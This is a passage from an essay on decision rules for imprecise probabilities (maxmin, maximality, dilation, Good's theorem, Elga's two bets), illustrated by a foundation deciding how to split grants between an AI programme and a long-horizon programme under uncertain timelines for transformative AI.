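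Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, objects that many of the criticisms don't apply to several newer models of ambiguity. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, concedes that the ambiguity-aversion literature has failed to show why Ellsberg's choices are rational, but he blames the requirement that a person rank every pair of options. If the funder prefers one option to another only when the first is better under every prior in the set, prior-by-prior updating causes no reversals. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say they are not criticising theories of this kind.

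For example, when maximality is applied to whole plans in 2026, it permits any plan that gives everything to the AI programme after "fast", everything to the long-horizon programme after "slow", or both. It excludes splitting the money evenly regardless of the reading, because following the signal is always better. In 2028 both revised ranges contain 0.375, so maximality then permits any split. The funder can therefore choose a permitted plan in 2026 and carry it out in 2028 without breaking the rule.

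The weakness of the permissive rule is that it doesn't require the funder to follow the plan. An even split is also permissible after either "fast" or "slow", so a funder who took each decision as it came could drift into the one policy that was ruled out at the start. The funder still has to remember the plan, but that is much easier than following maxmin, which requires carrying out a plan while believing that another choice has become better.

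### A foundation that makes grants every year

Most foundations decide on grants every year and can change their minds each time. To commit themselves, they could, for example, adopt a written policy in 2026 that ties the 2028 budget to a named measure of progress. They could make the policy harder to abandon by publishing it, signing conditional agreements with grantees, or handing the money to a trustee with instructions.

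The policy would be harder to keep to after a "slow" reading than after a "fast" one. A maxmin board that keeps to the best plan after "fast" accepts a lower expectation of 4.82 when it could have 5, and might well tolerate the difference. After "slow" it accepts 3.43, and it has to cut off all funding for the AI programme even though early arrival is still more likely than not under one of its forecasts, as the programme's grantees will presumably point out.

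There is little reason to commit to exactly 77%. Following the signal is simpler, and its lower expectation is 6.08, compared with 6.15 for the best plan. It does better than the best plan whenever q is above about 0.23, and by almost 1.4 at Kokotajlo's 0.8. Trustees can also explain it in a sentence, which would be difficult with the 77%.

A board that doesn't commit to anything will still act on the evidence eventually. Each "fast" reading doubles a forecaster's odds on early arrival, and each "slow" one divides them by three. If a new and independent reading came every year, two "fast" ones in a row would raise the panel's 0.2 to 0.5. The whole range would then be above 0.375, so even a maxmin board would move everything to the AI programme. Two "slow" ones in a row would lower Kokotajlo's 0.8 to 0.31, and the board would move everything the other way. The foundation might therefore lose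 a year or two of well-aimed grants to the inconsistency. It could lose more if successive readings mostly reflect the same trend, because the second would then add little to the first.

The board also has to decide whether past grants count. Suppose half of a two-year budget went to the AI programme in 2027. If the board wants its total grants to be safe against every forecast, it will give the other half to the long-horizon programme in 2028, after either reading. If it judges each year's grants separately, it will split the 2028 money evenly. Counting past grants protects the foundation's overall record, but it also makes new grants depend on money already spent, a sensitivity to sunk costs that Al-Najjar and Weinstein found embarrassing.

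The biggest practical danger of committing is that the measure stops meaning what the board thought it meant. FrontierMath scores rose so quickly in 2026 that a policy that defined "fast" by that test would have been out of date within a year. The trustees may also have changed by 2028, and a policy that forbids any departure would prevent the new ones from using anything they know that the old ones did not.

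A board could deal with this by allowing departures only for evidence it did not foresee when it set the policy. If the measure has stopped working, or a treaty has halted large training runs, the trustees should reconsider. If a trustee argues after a "fast" reading that the expert panel might have been right, the board can answer that it weighed that possibility in 2026, along with the good the policy would have done after a "slow" reading.

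## Free information and bets offered in turn

A maxmin funder who does not commit to a plan neither gains nor loses by seeing the 2028 signal. Other evidence can leave such a funder worse off than no evidence, in which case the funder would pay not to see it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone with a single probability never has a reason to pay to avoid evidence.

### Good's theorem

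Suppose a funder is sure that q = 0.5 and can read a free study before making the grant. A positive result would raise q to 0.9, a negative one would lower it to 0.1, and the two are equally likely.

| | Positive result (q = 0.9) | Negative result (q = 0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI programme | 9.2 | 2.8 | 6 |
| Long-horizon programme | 0.8 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Better of the two | 9.2 | 7.2 | 8.2 |

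Without the study, the funder has to pick one programme for both columns, and the better one averages 6. With the study, the funder can pick the better programme in each column, for an average of 8.2. The best entry in a column is never lower than the entry for a programme picked in advance, so reading the study cannot lower the average. In general, if P(k) is the probability of result k and v(j, k) is the expected value of option j after that result, then

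sum over k of P(k) × [largest v(j, k)] ≥ largest, over j, of [sum over k of P(k) × v(j, k)].

The two sides are equal if one option is best whatever the study's result, so a study has value only if it might change the decision.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, set out the theorem's conditions. The person must maximise expected value and update by Bayes' rule, and the evidence must be free, meaning that looking at it changes neither the options nor the value of any outcome. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to someone who is told the murderer's name before reading *Murder on the Orient Express*, since that spoils the book. It also concerns only expected value, so a study can still mislead. If the result is negative but arrival is early anyway, the funder who switched to the long-horizon programme does no good, whereas the same money would have done 10 units of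 good in the AI programme.

### A study the funder would pay not to read

Now suppose that q is still exactly 0.5 and the two results are still equally likely, but the funder doesn't know whether a positive result would be evidence for or against early arrival. Let r be the probability of early arrival after a positive result. The probability after a negative result must be 1 − r, so that the two average to 0.5. The funder's set contains every r from 0.1 to 0.9.

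Before the maxmin funder reads the study, q is 0.5 under every member of the set, so the funder backs the AI programme, which is worth 6 units of good. After either a positive or a negative result, q could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. This range contains the break-even probability, so the funder splits the budget evenly and does 5 units of good. A funder who foresees this would give up as much as 1 unit, a sixth of the grant's value, to avoid reading a free study.

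A maxmin funder cannot read the study and back the AI programme anyway, even though that plan is worth 6 under every member of the set. Once the result is in, the programme's lowest expected value is 2.8, so the funder prefers the guaranteed 5. The funder therefore cannot do what Bradley and Steele say any sensible person would do, which is to ignore unhelpful evidence rather than pay to remain ignorant of it.

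The loss can occur even if the study could provide only a little information. If r ran only from 0.37 to 0.63, both ranges would still barely include 0.375, and the funder's value would still fall from 6 to 5. Diminishing returns make the loss much smaller. With square-root returns, the value falls from 7.21 to 7.07.

Bradley and Steele's example uses two urns of ten marbles each, with ten black and ten white marbles split between them in an unknown way. A coin toss selects an urn, and a bet on a marble drawn from it pays 3 for black and loses 1 for white. The chance of black is 0.5, so the bet is worth 1. Someone who learns which urn the coin selected can no longer say anything about the chance of black, so the bet's expected value ranges from −1 to 3. A maxmin chooser would then decline the bet, and so would have paid up to 1 beforehand not to learn which urn it was.

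This seems to conflict with Good's theorem, by which free evidence is never harmful under a single distribution. Each member of the set is a single distribution, and under the member with r = 0.9, reading the study has an expected value of 8.2. Bradley and Steele explain that this figure assumes the later decision will be made using that member alone. If the decision is made by maxmin over the whole set, the result is an even split, worth 5 under every member, so reading is a mistake under every member.

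### When a range widens whatever the news

The funder's range for q widens from a single point to 0.1–0.9 after either result. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, call this a uniform loss of precision and note that it conflicts with Good's result. In 1993 they had worked out which sets of probabilities are prone to this loss.

Dilation requires the members to disagree about which way the evidence points. If the lower end of the range falls after a positive result, some member must have lowered q on seeing it, and so treats a positive result as evidence of late arrival. If the lower end also falls after a negative result, another member must have lowered q on seeing that. This member would have raised q after a positive result, and so treats it as evidence of early arrival. If the set includes mixtures, it also contains a member who considers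 the result irrelevant. In the funder's set, these three kinds of member have r at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 respectively. Conversely, dilation is certain if there are members of both opposing kinds at each end of the original range.

Evidence whose direction everyone accepts therefore cannot cause dilation, however much the members disagree about its strength. The 2028 signal was of this kind.

### Fault or fair response

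The philosopher Roger White thinks dilation discredits sets of probabilities. In his example, as Mahtani describes it, you know nothing about some claim P, but a friend knows whether it is true. The friend paints over both sides of a fair coin, then writes whichever of "P" and "not P" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. You watch the coin land with "P" facing up. It has therefore landed heads if and only if P is true, so you must now give heads and P the same probability, although before the toss you gave heads 0.5 and P anything from 0 to 1.

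White finds it absurd for your probability for heads to spread to the whole range from 0 to 1, since the label seems to carry no information about how a fair coin landed. But it would be just as odd for your probability for P to become exactly 0.5. You knew that one side or the other would come up, and if seeing either would move your probability for P to 0.5, it should have been 0.5 already.

Defenders of sets accept that the probability for heads spreads out. James Joyce and Scott Sturgeon consider a case where P is the claim that you have just won the lottery. You would be almost certain that your friend wrote "not P" on the heads side, so seeing "P" would be strong evidence of tails. The label can therefore be evidence about the toss, and whether it favors heads or tails depends on how likely P is. If you have no idea how likely P is, you have no idea which side the label favors. Richard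 Bradley (not Steele's co-author) adds that you lost no precision, because your probability for heads *given* that "P" lands upwards was imprecise from the start. The figure of 0.5 alone did not show this.

Bradley and Steele also side with the defenders. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, they ask whether a different updating rule or a restriction on which sets are reasonable could prevent dilation. In their 2016 paper, they argue that dilation is not a good reason to abandon the usual rule of updating each member separately.

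This seems right as an account of belief. A funder who says "exactly 0.5" but has no idea what the study means never knew enough to justify such a precise number. But it doesn't justify giving up a unit of good to avoid the study. That loss comes from combining the beliefs with maxmin, so a funder could keep the beliefs and still want a different decision rule.

### Evidence about arrival dates

Forecasters agree on which direction most evidence about AI timelines points. They disagree about how much a higher benchmark score or a faster coding agent matters, but few treat either as a sign that transformative AI is further away. This evidence may not settle the funder's choice, but it will not cause dilation.

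Evidence about politics and secrecy is more likely to widen a funder's range of probabilities for when transformative AI will arrive. If a leading company stops publishing its research, it may have found something valuable or it may have little to show. A serious accident might lead to a moratorium, or it might persuade governments to build their own systems as fast as possible. If the funder has no view about which reading is right, such news, or even its absence, would widen the range.

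Still, the extreme case is hard to imagine for arrival dates. In the urn example, the precise 0.5 comes from a known total of ten black marbles and ten white, but nothing similar fixes q. A funder who arrived at exactly 0.5 by weighing technical trends, politics and everything else should be able to say something about what the political news means. A milder case is more realistic. Suppose q runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so the maxmin funder backs the AI programme, whose lowest expected value is 5.2. If a study of government policy would widen the range to 0.3–0.7 whatever it found, the funder would give up as much as 0.2 to avoid the study.

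A foundation that wanted to avoid learning a study's results would make the grant a month before they were due, or decide not to commission the study, rather than pay not to see them. Either choice would look like ordinary decisiveness.

Research can also fail to help without causing dilation. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni points out that someone undecided about an AI pause could study the tractable parts of the question and remain just as undecided, if the answer still depends on the intractable parts. He concludes that such research would be futile. Dilation is worse, because the funder starts with a settled choice and loses it.

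### Whether another rule avoids the problem

Bradley and Steele favour maximality, and they prove that it never *requires* anyone to avoid free evidence. By Good's theorem, on each probability function in the set, reading the study and then choosing the option with the highest expected utility is at least as good as not reading. Maximality permits that choice after either result. So no function in the set makes it certain that reading will turn out worse, and reading is always permissible.

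Not reading the study may also be permissible, even if the funder has to pay to avoid it. Maximality permits any split of the budget after the study, so the value of reading under each member depends on which split the funder later chooses. For the member with r = 0.9, this value ranges from 1.8, if the funder backs the wrong programme after both results, to 8.2, while not reading is worth 6. On Bradley and Steele's version of the rule, the funder may pay up to 4.2 to avoid the study, because 6 − 4.2 is no worse than the lowest value of reading. That payment is 70% of the value of not reading.

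Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for sets of probabilities can do better. A rule like maxmin ranks every pair of options, but it sometimes reverses a preference when both options become part of a larger gamble. Suppose someone prefers X to Y, but prefers "Y if the coin lands heads, otherwise Z" to "X if the coin lands heads, otherwise Z". If they learn that the coin landed heads, they will choose X. Beforehand they wanted Y in that case, so they will pay not to learn the result. Maximality avoids such reversals by leaving some pairs unranked, but that leaves no grounds for forbidding the payment. Bradley and Steele therefore give up the principle that paying to avoid free evidence is always irrational, and keep only the weaker principle that it should never be the only permissible choice.

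### Elga's two bets

The other well-known objection does not depend on the agent receiving new evidence. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines two bets offered one right after the other. Applied to early arrival, the "late bet" loses 10 if arrival is early and wins 15 otherwise. The "early bet" wins 15 if arrival is early and loses 10 otherwise.

| | Early arrival | Late arrival | Expected value at q = 0.2 | Expected value at q = 0.8 |
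|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late bet | −10 | 15 | 10 | −5 |
| Early bet | 15 | −10 | −5 | 10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The bettor cares only about the money, knows from the start that both offers are coming, and learns nothing about arrival between them. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person will accept at least one bet, because refusing both is certain to be worse than accepting both. Anyone with a single q accepts at least one, because the late bet is attractive if q is below 0.6, the early bet is attractive if q is above 0.4, and every q meets at least one of these conditions.

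A maxmin funder whose q runs from 0.2 to 0.8 would refuse either bet if it were offered alone, since each has a lowest expected value of −5. Elga argues that no acceptable rule for choosing with a set of probabilities can prevent someone from refusing both. Permissive rules allow it because they treat each bet as optional. Betting according to the midpoint of the range avoids the problem but requires exact betting odds, and Elga asks why evidence too vague to fix a probability should fix those odds. Another possible response, that refusing the late bet narrows the range to 0.6–0.8 and so makes the early bet attractive, would let an action change someone's probabilities without new evidence, as if putting on a raincoat had to make a person more confident of rain.

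A maxmin funder who judges each bet alone can miss a sure gain of up to the width of the range, per unit at stake. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if arrival is early and another pays 1 if it is late, and the funder refuses either ticket at any price above 0.2. If each is offered for slightly more than 0.2, the funder will refuse both and miss a sure gain of nearly 0.6, because the pair costs just over 0.4 and is certain to pay 1.

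### Two grants and two committees

A foundation could easily face these bets as grants. One committee considers a grant that does 15 units of good if arrival is late but 10 units of harm if it is early, perhaps because it draws scarce people away from urgent work. A second committee considers a grant with these payoffs reversed, perhaps because it uses up public trust on a premature warning if arrival is late. Each committee applies maxmin to its own grant and refuses. Each refusal looks prudent by itself, but together the grants would have done 5 units of good whether arrival was early or late.

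Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich replied to Elga that a maxmin chooser with foresight would not do this. The chooser will accept the early bet after accepting the late one, because that turns a possible loss into a sure 5, but will refuse it after refusing the late one and end with nothing. A chooser who foresees both outcomes at the start therefore accepts the late bet. Elga agreed and withdrew his claim about maxmin in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, adding that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

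The funder takes both bets because it anticipates the second decision, and it pays to avoid the dilating study because it anticipates the decision that would follow. A defender of maxmin who relies on this foresight to answer Elga must also accept that it can lead an agent to pay to avoid free evidence.

Foresight helps the foundation only if each committee judges its grant by the foundation's total and expects the other to do the same. If they meet at the same time, both refusing is still a stable outcome, because neither committee can improve the total by approving its grant alone. If the first committee meets earlier and thinks the second will approve the matching grant with probability c, whatever the arrival date, the lowest expected total from approving is 5c − 5(1 − c) = 10c − 5. The first committee should therefore approve if it thinks the second is more likely than not to follow.

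### What the other replies concede

Chandler proves the point about foresight in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. A maxmin chooser takes at least one bet, whatever their range of probabilities, if they know their own beliefs, expect to remember their first choice, and are sure that when the second offer comes they will choose rationally and hold the same opinion about arrival. These are extra assumptions, but Chandler replies that Elga gave no reason to demand a result that holds without them. Elga cannot simply appeal to the principle that nobody should choose a worse option over a better one, because the bettor never chooses directly between taking both bets and taking neither.

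Chandler also finds that the foresight argument does not work for maximality, E-admissibility or interval dominance, because someone who follows any of these rules and meets all his conditions may still refuse both bets. He leaves open whether that counts against the rules. His finding bears on a forum post, also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, that relies on Elga to dismiss the claim that nobody has an impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action to another. Arguments for that claim usually use maximality, so Elga's bets do count somewhat against them, but a person could respond by changing the decision rule and keeping the set of probabilities.

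Some defenders of permissive rules think the rules need no change. Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person may favour one distribution for the first bet and another for the second. Teddy Seidenfeld recalled hearing that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of such a bet, and replied that "cowards may be rational". Sarah Moss argues that a person may refuse the first bet on one view, change their mind, and refuse the second on another. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and Mahtani counts them among those who think a rational person may refuse both bets. Accepting this reply means accepting that a rational person can knowingly pass up a certain gain. Elga admits he has no further argument against it and can only invite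 readers to imagine the case vividly.

Another reply assesses the whole sequence of choices. On one version, a sequence is permissible only if a single member of the set recommends all of it. This rules out refusing both bets, since every q favours at least one. On another version, a person who refuses the late bet also plans to accept the early one, and then follows that plan.

Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Under these proposals, she may refuse the early bet if nobody offered her the late one, but refusing it is irrational if she has already refused the late one. Yet her beliefs and the early bet's possible payoffs are the same in both situations. Elga thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is about as plausible as a rule against breaking mirrors. Defenders of planning have to concede that a past refusal can change what a person ought to do now, even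 when it doesn't affect the consequences.

A foundation can often avoid the dispute by sending both grants to one committee, which decides on them at a single meeting. The lowest expected value is 0 for approving neither grant, −5 for approving either one alone, and 5 for approving both, so a committee using maxmin approves both without needing foresight or a plan. This works only if the foundation knows about both grants in time. A committee that refuses the late grant in January and is surprised by the early one in June has not made the mistake Elga describes, because his bettor knows about both offers from the start.
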